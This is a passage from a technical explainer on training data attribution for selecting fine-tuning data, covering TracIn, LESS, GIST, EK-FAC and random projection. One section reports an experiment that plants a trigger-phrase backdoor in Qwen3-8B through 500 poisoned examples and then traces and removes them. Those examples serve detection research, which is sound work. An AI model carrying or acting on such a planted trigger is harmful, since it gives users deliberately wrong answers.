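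Li and colleagues measured how much each part matters on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures. They used logistic regression, which is simple enough to have a single minimum and a Hessian that can be computed accurately. For each of 1,000 test images, they ranked 1,000 training examples in several ways and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. τ was 0.043 between the rankings by exact change in loss after one step and by inverse-Hessian score. The two methods agreed on whether an example would raise or lower the loss in only 52% of cases. Taking five steps instead of one hardly changed the ranking (τ = 0.957), so the number of steps does not explain the disagreement. On a small convolutional network, τ between the one-step and inverse-Hessian rankings was 0.058.

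These figures somewhat overstate the conflict for data selection, where only the top of the ranking matters. The top 5% of the one-step and inverse-Hessian rankings shared 38% of their examples on FashionMNIST and 28% in the network, compared with 5% expected by chance. Even so, someone selecting 5% of the data would get a largely different training set depending on which ranking they used.

The other two parts of the framework also changed the rankings. Measuring the logit of the correct class (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) instead of the loss gave a τ of 0.408. On FashionMNIST, removing an example and giving it a tiny extra weight produced almost the same ranking (τ of 0.980), but τ fell to 0.771 when the extra weight was 10,000 times larger. In the convolutional network, rankings by extra weight and by a local version of leave-one-out were practically unrelated.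 Influence functions can therefore predict the effect of removal reasonably well in a model with a single minimum but poorly in a neural network.

### Finding harmful examples

In a more practical test, Li and colleagues gave 20% of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs a wrong label and used 5,000 correctly labeled photographs as queries. Each method ranked the training photographs, and they scored the ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is higher when the mislabeled photographs are closer to the top. A random ranking scored 0.198. When the behavior was the loss on the query images, one-step inner products scored 0.401, TracIn 0.349 and an inverse-Hessian method 0.535. When it was the logit of the correct class, TracIn rose to 0.602 and the inverse-Hessian method fell to 0.421.

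The researchers then removed the 10% of images that looked most harmful and retrained. Test accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points for TracIn with the logit, 1.1 points for TracIn with the loss and 1.4 points for the inverse-Hessian method with the loss. Removing random images lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The choice of behavior therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between the identity matrix and the inverse Hessian. TracIn did best here even though it has no curvature term.

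The language-model experiments used Qwen3-8B and 5,000 science questions. Of these, 500 planted a backdoor that made the model give a wrong answer when a certain phrase appeared in a certain context. The backdoor worked on 81% of test questions. A random ranking of the training examples scored 0.105 at finding the 500.

| Method | Loss on the whole response | Logit of the planted answer |
|---|---|---|
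| One-step inner product | 0.092 | 0.221 |
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.872 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.183 |

The poisoned examples contained a normal explanation followed by a wrong answer, so averaging the loss over the whole response gives little weight to the one token that matters. Retraining without the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest by the logit cut the backdoor's success rate to 5%, as low as retraining without exactly the poisoned examples. Removing the 500 that LESS ranked highest by the logit left it at 81%. TracIn's advantage was less consistent on Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned the backdoor less well. On that model, TracIn scored 0.464 with the logit, about the same as the one-step inner product.

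These tests measure how well a method finds examples that someone planted to cause a specific behavior. LESS's failure on them shows that an example's high LESS score for a query is weak evidence that the example caused the model's answer. It does not show that LESS selects poor training data, because LESS is normally used to select examples that help with a whole task.

### When the training set holds near-copies

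Garima and colleagues consider removing an example a poor way to measure its influence when the training set contains near-copies of it. If the two-weight model's training set held A twice, training would end at $(1.5,-1)$ whether it used one copy or both. Each copy's leave-one-out influence would therefore be zero, even though removing both copies would raise the test loss by 0.875. The inner product at $(1,0)$ would still be 2 for each copy.

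But the same example also shows a weakness of the one-step score. Each copy scores 2, even though the model could do without one of them. The score describes the effect of a small change to the current model and carries no information about the parameters that a run without the example would reach. Leave-one-out gives a duplicated source no credit, which is a fault when tracing where a model learned something, but someone deciding what to delete from a dataset needs to know which examples are redundant.

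Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how repetition affects the scores in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters on invented facts, so that they knew which documents had taught each fact, and measured what share of those documents each method ranked at the top. When the number of differently worded documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, EK-FAC's share fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The share for TRAK, which combines randomly projected gradients with approximate curvature, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. The plain inner product and TracIn stayed below 0.35 throughout.

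Yu and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to averaging over tokens. Only a few tokens in each document state the fact, and the scores of the other tokens outweigh theirs. The results therefore do not settle whether the effect of removal is the right thing to estimate, but they show that a curvature term does not protect against repetition.

### Scoring methods against retraining

A reference for judging influence scores has to come from retraining, and the effect of removing one example is usually too small to measure reliably. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) avoids this by using large random subsets. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, describe the procedure. One draws subsets $S_1$ to $S_M$, typically half of the training data each, trains several models on every subset, and records how well they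 do on average on a query $q$. Call this result $F_q(S_m)$; it can be the negative of the loss, so that higher is better. The attribution method predicts the result by adding up the scores of the subset's members:

$$G_q(S_m)=\sum_{z\in S_m}\text{score}(z,q)$$

The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the results, averaged over $Q$ queries:

$$\text{LDS}=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q}\text{Spearman}_{m=1,\dots,M}\big(G_q(S_m),\,F_q(S_m)\big)$$

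The Spearman correlation compares only rank orders. An LDS of 1 would mean that the summed scores put all the subsets in the right order for every query, and an LDS of 0 would mean that they are no use for predicting the order. Since the scores are summed, a method can do badly either because its individual scores are wrong or because the combined effect of several examples isn't the sum of their separate effects.

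Randomness in training also lowers the LDS. Let $\lambda$ now be the variance from this randomness divided by the variance from the choice of subset. Vary and colleagues show that with $R$ training runs per subset, the measured correlation is the true one divided by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$. The formula is for ordinary correlation, but the effect on Spearman's is similar. For GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters, they estimate $\lambda$ at 0.39, so a perfect method would reach about 0.85 with one run per subset and 0.96 with five. For an image classifier trained from scratch, $\lambda$ was 3.43, so a perfect method would reach only about 0.77 even with five runs.

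In their experiments, EK-FAC reached an LDS of 0.464 on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, with influence scores averaged over ten models and five training runs per subset. Noise accounts for little of the gap between this LDS and a perfect 1. Squaring the correlation suggests the influence scores explain roughly a fifth of the variation in how the subsets rank.

Heo and colleagues used the LDS to compare several methods on GPT-2 with 100 random subsets of the training data. EK-FAC predicted the results of retraining better than the inner product of gradients at the final checkpoint did. This did not test TracIn at its best, because late checkpoints have small gradients and add little to its estimate. The result is also expected under the framework of Li and colleagues, because the LDS tests predictions of retraining, while the inner product estimates the effect of a single step.

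*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes learning from data how heavily each part of the model should count, instead of using the identity matrix or the inverse Hessian. On a GPT-2 model trained from scratch, the learned weights raised the LDS of TracIn, TRAK, EK-FAC and another curvature-based method, so the approximate Hessians in use evidently do not weight the parameters ideally either. The paper also reports a test that trains the finished model for one step on the 128 training examples with the highest scores for a query, then measures how much the probability of the query text rises. This kind of test is a better check of one-step scores than the LDS, which suits questions about what a different training set would have produced.

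Most LDS values come from small models because measuring LDS takes so much compute. Vary and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 400 subsets with 20 random seeds each, or 8,000 runs, although their corrections for noise allow far fewer. For models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, Heo and colleagues considered retraining impractical and measured agreement with EK-FAC's rankings instead. On GPT-2, methods that agreed more closely with EK-FAC also tended to have a higher LDS. This supports using agreement with EK-FAC to compare approximations to it, but agreement doesn't show how well EK-FAC itself predicts retraining in models of the size that people now fine-tune.

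### Removing, reweighting and rewriting examples

A more direct test is to change the highest-scoring examples and retrain. Yu and colleagues did this on a benchmark that traces factual statements to training text. When they removed the largest number of top-ranked documents, the model's accuracy on the facts fell by 7% with the plain inner product ranking, 8% with TRAK and 30% with EK-FAC.

All three methods did better when the loss was the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of cross-entropy, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to a token. The cross-entropy gradient is $(1-p)$ times the log-odds gradient, so a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence contributes only 1% as much under cross-entropy, even if it states the fact. When Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, the drop in accuracy grew to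 23% for the inner product and 46% for EK-FAC. TRAK reached 40% with log-odds alone. The gap between the inner product and EK-FAC stayed at 23 percentage points, so changing the loss did not make up for the inner product's missing curvature term.

Luo and colleagues got a much less encouraging result for removal in ordinary instruction tuning. They studied abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer, in four models with one to seven billion parameters. They scored the fine-tuning data using EK-FAC and 300 example queries, then selected the 2.5% with the highest scores, which should strengthen abstention, and the 2.5% with the lowest, which should weaken it. One high-scoring example paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal. They then deleted each group or doubled its weight and retrained from the same base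 model, with the data in the same order.

Neither deleting nor doubling examples worked reliably. The effects were unstable during training and sometimes went in the wrong direction, and the modified runs did not outperform the unmodified one. With other weights, larger changes did not consistently produce larger effects. Results were similar for refusing harmful requests. On one safety benchmark, the unmodified model scored 0.841, compared with 0.816 after doubling the weight of examples that should strengthen refusal and 0.863 after doubling the weight of those that should weaken it. Differences this small may be noise, but they show no sign of the predicted effect.

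Rewriting the selected examples did work. The researchers kept the instructions and replaced the answers with ones that decline to answer. The share of unanswerable questions that the seven-billion-parameter model declined rose from 47% to 60% after they rewrote the high-scoring examples, to 63% after they rewrote the low-scoring ones, and to only 50% after they rewrote random ones. Answers that encouraged the opposite behavior lowered the share. In a comparison on the smallest model, examples chosen by EK-FAC scores were also better targets for rewriting than those chosen by the plain inner product.

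Luo and colleagues stress that rewriting does not test the original prediction, because a new answer gives the example a new gradient. The rewriting results show that the scores identify examples whose instructions are relevant to the behavior, which is why even the low-scoring ones were good targets, but they don't show that the original answers teach the behavior. Someone choosing fine-tuning data normally keeps the answers as they are, so the weak results for deletion and doubling matter more for that choice.

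They do not rule out that selection works, however. Deleting 2.5% of a dataset leaves many similar examples behind, whereas selecting 5% of a pool discards nearly all of them. Removal also left few similar examples behind in the backdoor experiment, where it worked almost perfectly. The model could have learned the behavior only from the 500 planted examples, and TracIn had found most of them.

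## Adjusting the formula for answer length and the Adam optimizer

TracIn's formula describes training with plain stochastic gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam. LESS therefore replaces the candidate example's gradient with the update that Adam would make from it. TracIn's formula also gives the most extreme scores to examples with large gradients, which in instruction tuning are mostly examples with short answers, so LESS replaces the inner product with cosine similarity.

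### Why short answers get extreme scores

An example's loss is the average loss over the $T$ tokens of its answer, so its gradient is the average of $T$ token gradients. These point in different directions and partly cancel out, more so in longer answers. The gradient's norm (its length as a vector) should therefore fall as answers get longer, and Xia and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between the norm and answer length across their training datasets.

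They also sketch a simple model of the effect. Suppose each token gradient consists of a part $\mu$ that all tokens of the answer share, plus independent random noise with a mean squared norm of $\sigma^2$. The noise averages out, and the expected squared norm of the example's gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\rVert^2=\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

If $\mu$ has norm 1 and $\sigma$ is 10, the typical norm is about 10 for a one-token answer, 3.3 for ten tokens and 1.4 for 100. Xia and colleagues doubt that real noise is independent, because the tokens of an answer are related in meaning.

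In this model, the extra noise in a short answer's gradient is as likely to lower its inner product with a query gradient as to raise it. Examples with short answers are therefore overrepresented at both ends of the ranking. Data selection takes only the top end, so short answers are overrepresented in the selected set too. The bias also affects which sources the data come from, because answer length differs between sources. In the pool used for LESS, answers averaged 31 tokens in one collection built from existing datasets and 213 in one written by people.

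The preference for short answers is correct for a single training step, because an example with a short answer does tend to produce a larger step when each example's loss is averaged over its tokens. Training on many such examples is harmful, however, because a model trained only on short answers doesn't learn to write long ones. Princeton University's *Using LESS Data to Tune Models*, a blog post about the method, argues that the bias is a reason to select single tokens instead of whole examples, since only some tokens in an answer help with the target task. But that would require a separate gradient for every token, which takes too much computation.

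### Using the cosine instead

Cosine similarity removes the gradient norm from the comparison, which can change a ranking. For example, the two-weight model at $w=(1,0)$ predicts 0.5 for a new candidate C with $x=(0.5,0.5)$ and $y=1$, so C's gradient is $(-0.25,-0.25)$. The test gradient is still $(-1,-1)$.

| Candidate | Gradient | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 0) | 2 | 0.71 |
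| B | (0, 1) | −1 | −0.71 |
| C | (−0.25, −0.25) | 0.5 | 1 |

A's inner product with the test gradient is four times C's, but C has the higher cosine because its gradient points in exactly the same direction as the test gradient. At a learning rate of 0.1, a step on A lowers the test loss by 0.18 and a step on C by 0.049. If both steps moved the weights by the same distance, 0.2, the loss would fall by 0.18 for A and 0.24 for C. The cosine thus ranks candidates by how much the loss falls per unit of distance the weights move.

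With the cosine, however, the score no longer predicts the size of the change in loss, and summing scores over a run no longer approximates the total fall. An example that the model already fits almost exactly can also get a top score. With $x=(1,1)$ and $y=1.01$, a candidate would have the gradient $(-0.01,-0.01)$ and a cosine of 1, like C, although a step on it would lower the test loss by only about 0.002. But the cosine keeps mislabeled examples and other outliers from ranking highly merely because their gradients are long.

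Training itself does not normalize each example's gradient, so in a minibatch containing both A and C, A still has much more effect on the step. Adam's insensitivity to scale makes up for short gradients only when all the gradients are short. Examples like C could therefore work well as an entire training set, but a few of them mixed in with examples like A would contribute little.

Xia and colleagues tested the change by selecting 5% of the pool twice, once with raw gradients and once with normalized gradients, and fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on each selection. The table gives the benchmark score, with the average answer length in tokens in brackets.

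| Selection | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 (105) | 52.7 (105) | 38.9 (105) |
| Raw gradients | 47.3 (11) | 52.3 (20) | 37.4 (19) |
| Normalized gradients | 50.2 (15) | 56.2 (44) | 41.5 (101) |

Selection with raw gradients averaged 45.7, slightly below the 46.0 for random selection, while normalization raised the average to 49.3. Raw gradients did worst relative to random selection on BBH, where the model has to write out its reasoning, and beat it only on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter. This pattern fits the explanation that selecting too many short answers does harm.

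There is also some evidence that longer answers help regardless of gradients. *GIST* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an alternative to LESS, included a baseline that selects the longest examples. This baseline beat random choice on all three models tested, by 0.8 to 1.4 points on average, though LESS beat both. Min, Huang and colleagues treat length as a stand-in for a large gradient, but Xia and colleagues found that long answers tend to have small gradients when the loss is averaged over tokens.

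Even with normalization, the answers selected for MMLU averaged only 15 tokens, while those selected for BBH were about as long as randomly selected ones. The selected answers seem to be similar in length to the target task's own answers, which raises the question of how much of a gradient's direction comes from the form of an answer.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, found that normalized scores are also linked to the length of the answers in the query set. They used LESS scores from Llama-3-8B to select data for seven benchmarks at once, with the same number of query examples for each. For six of the benchmarks, the average score was higher when the query answers were shorter, with a correlation of −0.769. The exception was IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

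This matters because LESS ranks each candidate by its highest score on any target task, so a task with generally higher scores gets more of the selected examples. MMLU had the shortest answers and the highest average score, and more examples in the 10% selection scored highest on MMLU than on any other task. The resulting model still scored only 64.7 on MMLU, compared with 64.9 after random selection. Dai and colleagues' balancing method therefore begins by putting the scores for all query examples on the same scale.

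It is less clear that answer length causes the difference. There are only six benchmarks, and they differ in much more than length. Across individual query examples, the correlation was only −0.083, and there was no clear negative trend within any benchmark. Dai and colleagues suggest that averaging over tokens may distort a gradient's direction as well as its norm. The simple noise model doesn't explain the result, since extra noise in a short answer's gradient should pull its cosines toward zero instead of raising them.

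### From the gradient to Adam's update

The other change adapts the training step in the formula to Adam. The Taylor expansion holds for any optimizer, but for Adam one has to calculate how the parameters would move if the next step used the candidate $z$.

Let $g=\nabla\ell(z;\theta^t)$ be the candidate's gradient. Adam first updates its running averages of gradients, $m$, and of squared gradients, $v$:

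$$m^{t+1}=\beta_1m^t+(1-\beta_1)\,g,\qquad v^{t+1}=\beta_2v^t+(1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

All operations, including the square, apply to each parameter separately. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, typically 0.9 and 0.999, determine how slowly old gradients fade.

Both averages start at zero, so they are too small early in training. Adam corrects for this by dividing them by factors that approach 1 as training goes on:

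$$\hat m^{t+1}=\frac{m^{t+1}}{1-\beta_1^{t+1}},\qquad \hat v^{t+1}=\frac{v^{t+1}}{1-\beta_2^{t+1}}$$

The step is then

$$\theta^{t+1}-\theta^t=-\eta_t\,\Gamma(z,\theta^t),\qquad \Gamma(z,\theta^t)=\frac{\hat m^{t+1}}{\sqrt{\hat v^{t+1}}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Substituting this into the Taylor expansion gives the predicted fall in the loss on a query example $q$:

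$$\ell(q;\theta^t)-\ell(q;\theta^{t+1})\approx\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta^t)\cdot\Gamma(z,\theta^t)$$

LESS replaces the inner product with the cosine and adds up the scores from the $N$ epochs of its trial run:

$$\text{Inf}_{\text{Adam}}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\!\big(\nabla\ell(q;\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the checkpoint after epoch $i$ and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in that epoch. Xia and colleagues use the average because the learning rate changes during an epoch, and an example shouldn't score higher just because training reached it when the rate was high. The running averages $m$ and $v$ also come from the trial run. This makes the method more circular, because the scores now depend on the gradients of earlier training data as well as on the parameters.

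### What momentum does to the ranking

With $\beta_1=0.9$, the candidate's gradient enters $m^{t+1}$ with a weight of only 0.1. The remaining term, $0.9\,m^t$, is the same for every candidate. It can still change the ranking, because LESS uses the cosine and this term affects both the direction and the norm of $\Gamma$. If LESS used inner products instead, and $v$ were about the same for all candidates, the term would add the same amount to every score and leave the ranking unchanged.

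Suppose earlier steps in the two-weight model have left $m^t=(0,1)$, and ignore the division by $\sqrt{\hat v}$. Candidate A then gives the update $(-0.2,0.9)$, and C gives $(-0.025,0.875)$. Their cosines with the test gradient are −0.54 and −0.69. Both are negative, although a step on either candidate alone would lower the test loss. A again ranks above C, because C's short gradient hardly changes the direction set by the shared momentum. Momentum can therefore restore some of the advantage of long gradients that the cosine was meant to remove.

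How much this matters depends on the norm of a single example's gradient relative to that of $m^t$. The running average $m^t$ combines many minibatches of 128 examples, so much of its noise cancels, and a single gradient's norm may be many times larger. Xia and colleagues found that the norm of $\Gamma$ decays rapidly as answers get longer. If the shared part dominated at every answer length, this norm would be nearly constant, so the candidate's own gradient must matter a good deal, at least for short answers, with the shared part mattering more as answers get longer.

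### Rescaling each parameter

Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ also changes the gradient's direction. For example, a query gradient of $(-1,-1)$ and a candidate gradient of $(-2,-0.1)$ have a cosine of 0.74, because the candidate gradient lies almost entirely along the first parameter. If recent gradients had a typical size of 2 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second, Adam without momentum would divide the candidate gradient by these values to get $(-1,-1)$, raising the cosine to 1. The candidate's small second entry then counts as much as its large first one, because Adam would move both parameters by the same amount.

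LESS transforms only the candidate's gradient. In its derivation, training moves the parameters along the Adam update $\Gamma$, and the query gradient measures only how the loss responds to that movement. No training step uses the query example, so it has no Adam update.

As a result, the score is no longer symmetric. If the query and the candidate in the example swap roles, the new candidate gradient $(-1,-1)$ becomes $(-0.5,-10)$ after scaling, and its cosine with the new query gradient $(-2,-0.1)$ is only 0.10. The inner product is 2 either way, but the cosine changes because it divides by the norm of the scaled candidate gradient and the norm of the unscaled query gradient.

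### How much the Adam version helps

Xia and colleagues compared the Adam version with two simpler ones. SGD uses the plain gradient. SignGD keeps only the sign of each entry, as Adam's first step does, because $\hat m$ is then $g$ and $\hat v$ is $g^2$. Earlier theoretical work by Malladi and colleagues suggested that signs might approximate Adam decently throughout fine-tuning. Taking signs also removes the effect of answer length on the norm, because all sign vectors without zeros have the same norm. For this comparison, the trial run used the whole pool instead of 5% of it.

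| Benchmark | Random | SignGD | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| TyDiQA | 52.7 | 54.8 | 58.1 | 57.9 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 39.0 | 40.0 | 41.9 |
| Average | 46.0 | 47.8 | 49.7 | 50.5 |

Selection with the plain gradient (SGD) beat random selection by 3.7 points, and the Adam version beat it by 4.5. Most of the 0.8-point difference comes from BBH, and the plain gradient did slightly better on TyDiQA. The comparison does not report variation between runs. In the main LESS experiments with the same model, standard deviations on these benchmarks were 0.5 to 0.7 points, so Adam's advantage over SGD is plausible but small. SignGD did clearly worse than both, perhaps because it gives near-zero entries, which are mostly noise, the same weight as large ones.

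These differences in final performance don't show how differently the versions rank the data. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared raw, unit-norm and Adam-adjusted gradients, and gradients adjusted by an approximate inverse Hessian. They used LoRA to fine-tune seven language models with up to eight billion parameters on five datasets, and scored 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 model-dataset combinations.

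The four kinds of gradient gave broadly similar results for which documents resemble each other, but less similar rankings of the documents for a particular test example. The Hessian-adjusted scores had negligible rank correlation with the others.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and only pairs of methods of the same type, such as two gradient methods, regularly exceeded 75% accuracy. Even for these pairs, accuracy depended on the dataset. For Adam-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted gradients, it was only 56% on a general instruction-tuning dataset and 11 to 20 percentage points higher on the others.

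They conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents while disagreeing on the full ranking. But a ranking consists of such pairwise comparisons, so good agreement on random pairs should produce a substantial rank correlation. The gap may arise because they fitted a separate prediction rule for each test example and allowed negative weights, so a method that ranked documents in exactly the opposite order would count as perfectly predictable. For data selection, the two methods would not agree at all, because the documents at the top of one ranking would be at the bottom of the other.

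The Adam-adjusted scores in this study also differ from LESS scores because Schoenegger and Roth transformed the gradients of the test examples as well as those of the training documents. They did not train models on the selected data, so the study can't show which version of the gradient is best for selecting training data.

### GIST and the coupling of LoRA parameters

Adam scales each parameter separately. Min and colleagues object that this ignores how parameters interact, especially in LoRA. LoRA adds the product $BA$ to a weight matrix, so the effect of changing an entry of $A$ depends on the entries of $B$. If both are single numbers $a$ and $b$, changing $a$ has no effect while $b$ is zero. These interactions appear as off-diagonal entries in the Hessian, which scaling each parameter separately cannot reproduce.

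They prove a result about entries in the same row of $A$, which are coupled whenever the loss curvature couples the corresponding directions in the full weight matrix. Because this coupling comes from the full weight matrix and not from LoRA, the result doesn't show that separate scaling works worse for LoRA than for ordinary fine-tuning.

It is also unclear what the score should predict. Min and colleagues treat Adam's scaling as a crude substitute for the inverse Hessian, and argue that selection should approximate the ideal step given full knowledge of the curvature. LESS uses Adam's update because the final model will be trained with Adam. Even a score that described the ideal step perfectly could predict what Adam does less accurately than a score based on Adam's update.

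Their alternative, GIST, works as follows:

1. Train the model with LoRA for one epoch on a random 5% of the pool.
2. Compute the plain gradients of all query examples and stack them as the rows of a matrix.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the query gradients. Keep enough of them to cover about 95% of the variation: 150 directions for MMLU and 9 for TyDiQA.
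4. Project the candidate and query gradients onto these directions and compute their cosines. Each candidate's score is its highest cosine with any query example.

If GIST keeps every direction that the query gradients span, the projection leaves the inner product of candidate and query unchanged. It changes only the norm of the candidate gradient, by removing the part outside these directions. A candidate can therefore score highly even if most of its gradient is irrelevant to the target task. With a single query example there is only one direction, so every candidate with a positive inner product gets a cosine of exactly 1. A, C and the almost-learned example in the two-weight model would all tie, so the method depends on a varied query set.

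GIST doesn't closely approximate the inverse Hessian either. The inverse Hessian gives the most weight to directions in which the loss is nearly flat, whereas GIST keeps directions that its theory predicts will have high curvature and doesn't reweight them. Min and colleagues acknowledge that GIST recovers directions without their scale, and say they chose this to avoid numerical problems.

In their experiments, GIST did better than LESS on average. The table shows the gain over the untuned model, averaged over MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH. Each selection contained 5% of the pool that Xia and colleagues had used.

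| Model | Random | LESS | GIST | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +2.6 | +5.9 | +6.2 | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.9 | +3.3 | +4.5 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −1.2 | +1.1 | +1.5 | +0.9 |

GIST won six of the nine comparisons with LESS on single benchmarks, but several of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. Its clearest advantage was on Llama-3.2-3B, though much of that may come from the choice of checkpoint, because LESS used four checkpoints and GIST used only the first. When GIST also used four, its average score on that model fell from 57.8 to 56.8, just above the 56.6 for LESS. On TyDiQA, selecting data with only the first checkpoint gave 69.2, compared with 64.3 for only the fourth.

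Min and colleagues did not report LESS with only the first checkpoint on this model, so we can't separate the effect of the projection from that of the checkpoint. A test on MMLU suggests that dropping the weaker directions matters little. Keeping all 285 directions gave a score of 62.5, compared with 62.9 for the best 150 and 62.1 for 10.

The savings are more certain. According to the abstract of *GIST*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, the method needs 0.29% of the storage and 25% of the computing time of LESS. The time saved comes mainly from using one checkpoint instead of four, which cut the trial run and the gradient computation from 54 to 13.5 hours on a single A100 graphics processor. But GIST's projection depends on the target task, so selecting data for a new task later means computing the candidate gradients again, which takes 12 hours each time, while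 LESS can reuse its stored gradients. If the tasks came one after another, GIST would have used more total computing time than LESS by the fifth task.

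## Storing compressed gradients for a large pool of examples

LESS compares gradients for every candidate example at every checkpoint, and the raw gradients are far too large to keep. Xia and colleagues had a pool of 270,679 examples, four checkpoints, and 135 million LoRA parameters. Storing the raw gradients would take 146 trillion numbers, or 292 terabytes at two bytes each. LESS therefore compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers, which reduces the total to 17.7 gigabytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary laptop.

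Compressing the gradients saves space but doesn't reduce the work of computing them. Computing them took 48 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, or about 0.16 seconds per gradient, and required as many forward and backward passes through the model as training on the whole pool for four epochs. For a single target task, LESS therefore doesn't reduce the total computation. It is worthwhile if the selected data produce a better model than the whole pool does, or if the stored gradients can be reused for many tasks.

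### The LESS pipeline

LESS works as follows:

1. **Warm-up.** Fine-tune a selection model with LoRA for four epochs on a random 5% of the pool. After each epoch, save the LoRA parameters and Adam's running averages.
2. **Candidate features.** At each checkpoint, compute the LoRA gradient of every candidate, convert it into Adam's update, project it to 8,192 numbers and store the result.
3. **Query features.** For a new target task, compute the plain gradients of the query examples at the same checkpoints and project them with the same random matrix. Average them within each subtask, such as a single subject in MMLU.
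4. **Scoring.** At each checkpoint, compute the cosine between each candidate and each subtask. Add up the cosines, weighted by learning rate, and give each candidate its highest score on any subtask.
5. **Training.** Fine-tune the target model on the 5% of candidates with the highest scores.

The warm-up and the candidate features don't depend on the target task, so this work is done only once for each pool. A new task requires only the query gradients (1,140 for MMLU) and less than a minute of comparisons.

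Adam's scaling has to come before the projection, because Adam scales each parameter's gradient separately and each projected number mixes the gradients of all the parameters. The query gradients can be averaged before or after the projection, with the same result.

### What random projection preserves

To get one projected number, LESS gives every entry of the gradient a random sign and adds them all up. It repeats this with 8,192 different sets of signs, using the same sets for all examples. For a gradient $g$ with $P$ entries, this can be written as

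$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\,R\,g$$

where $R$ is a matrix with $k$ rows and $P$ columns whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The factor $1/\sqrt{k}$ keeps the length about the same and cancels out in the cosine.

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have an inner product of 24. If the two signs are the same, the sums are 7 and 7 (or −7 and −7), and their product is 49. If the signs differ, the sums are 1 and −1, and their product is −1. The two cases are equally likely, so the average product is 24. A single set of signs gives a poor estimate, but the average over thousands of sets is accurate.

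When two nearly perpendicular gradients are each compressed to $k$ numbers, the typical error in their cosine is $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.011 for 8,192 numbers and 0.031 for 1,024. The error doesn't depend on the number of entries in the original gradients, so the method works for vectors with 135 million entries.

The usual justification is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) state in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*. A projection size proportional to $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to preserve all pairwise distances among $n$ vectors to within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$. Doubling the pool therefore requires hardly any more numbers per example, but halving the error requires four times as many. The lemma also covers cosines, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine.

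The lemma does not guarantee that candidates stay in the same order. If two candidates have cosines of 0.020 and 0.025 with a query, an error of 0.011 can easily swap them. Such swaps matter little for choosing 13,500 examples, since most involve candidates with similar scores, but they matter more for finding the single most influential example.

The lemma also does not cover the inverse Hessian in influence functions. Hu and colleagues prove that, without damping, the projection needs at least as many dimensions as the rank of the curvature matrix, which in large models is typically about the number of training examples. Damping lowers the requirement. This problem affects TRAK but not LESS, which has no inverse Hessian. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that TRAK's rankings stay useful when the projection is large enough and get worse as it shrinks.

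The random matrix is too large to store (1.1 trillion entries for LESS), so the software generates it piece by piece as needed. Gradients of a whole model, without LoRA, need a more efficient method. A layer's gradient is a sum over tokens, and each term combines the layer's input with the gradient at its output. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces losses of safety back to training data, uses a method that projects these two vectors separately during the backward pass, so the full gradient never exists in memory. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, projecting each vector to 64 numbers compresses the gradient to 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers and needs two matrices with 262,144 entries each. A single matrix acting on the full gradient would need 69 billion entries to give a result of the same size.

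Besides matrices of random signs, *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for data attribution, offers matrices with normally distributed entries, matrices that are mostly zeros, and a mask that keeps a random subset of the gradient's entries. The library generates the matrix or mask from a fixed seed, because projected gradients are comparable only if they were produced with the same one.

### What the shortcuts cost

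Xia and colleagues varied the amount of warm-up data, the number of checkpoints and the size of the projection. The table shows the average score of Llama-2-7B on MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH. Random selection averaged 46.0.

| What varied | Setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up data | None | 46.2 |
| | 5% of the pool | 49.3 |
| | 25% | 49.9 |
| | 100% | 50.5 |
| Checkpoints | One | 47.8 |
| | Four | 49.3 |
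| Projection size | 1,024 | 48.4 |
| | 2,048 | 48.8 |
| | 4,096 | 49.2 |
| | 8,192 | 49.7 |

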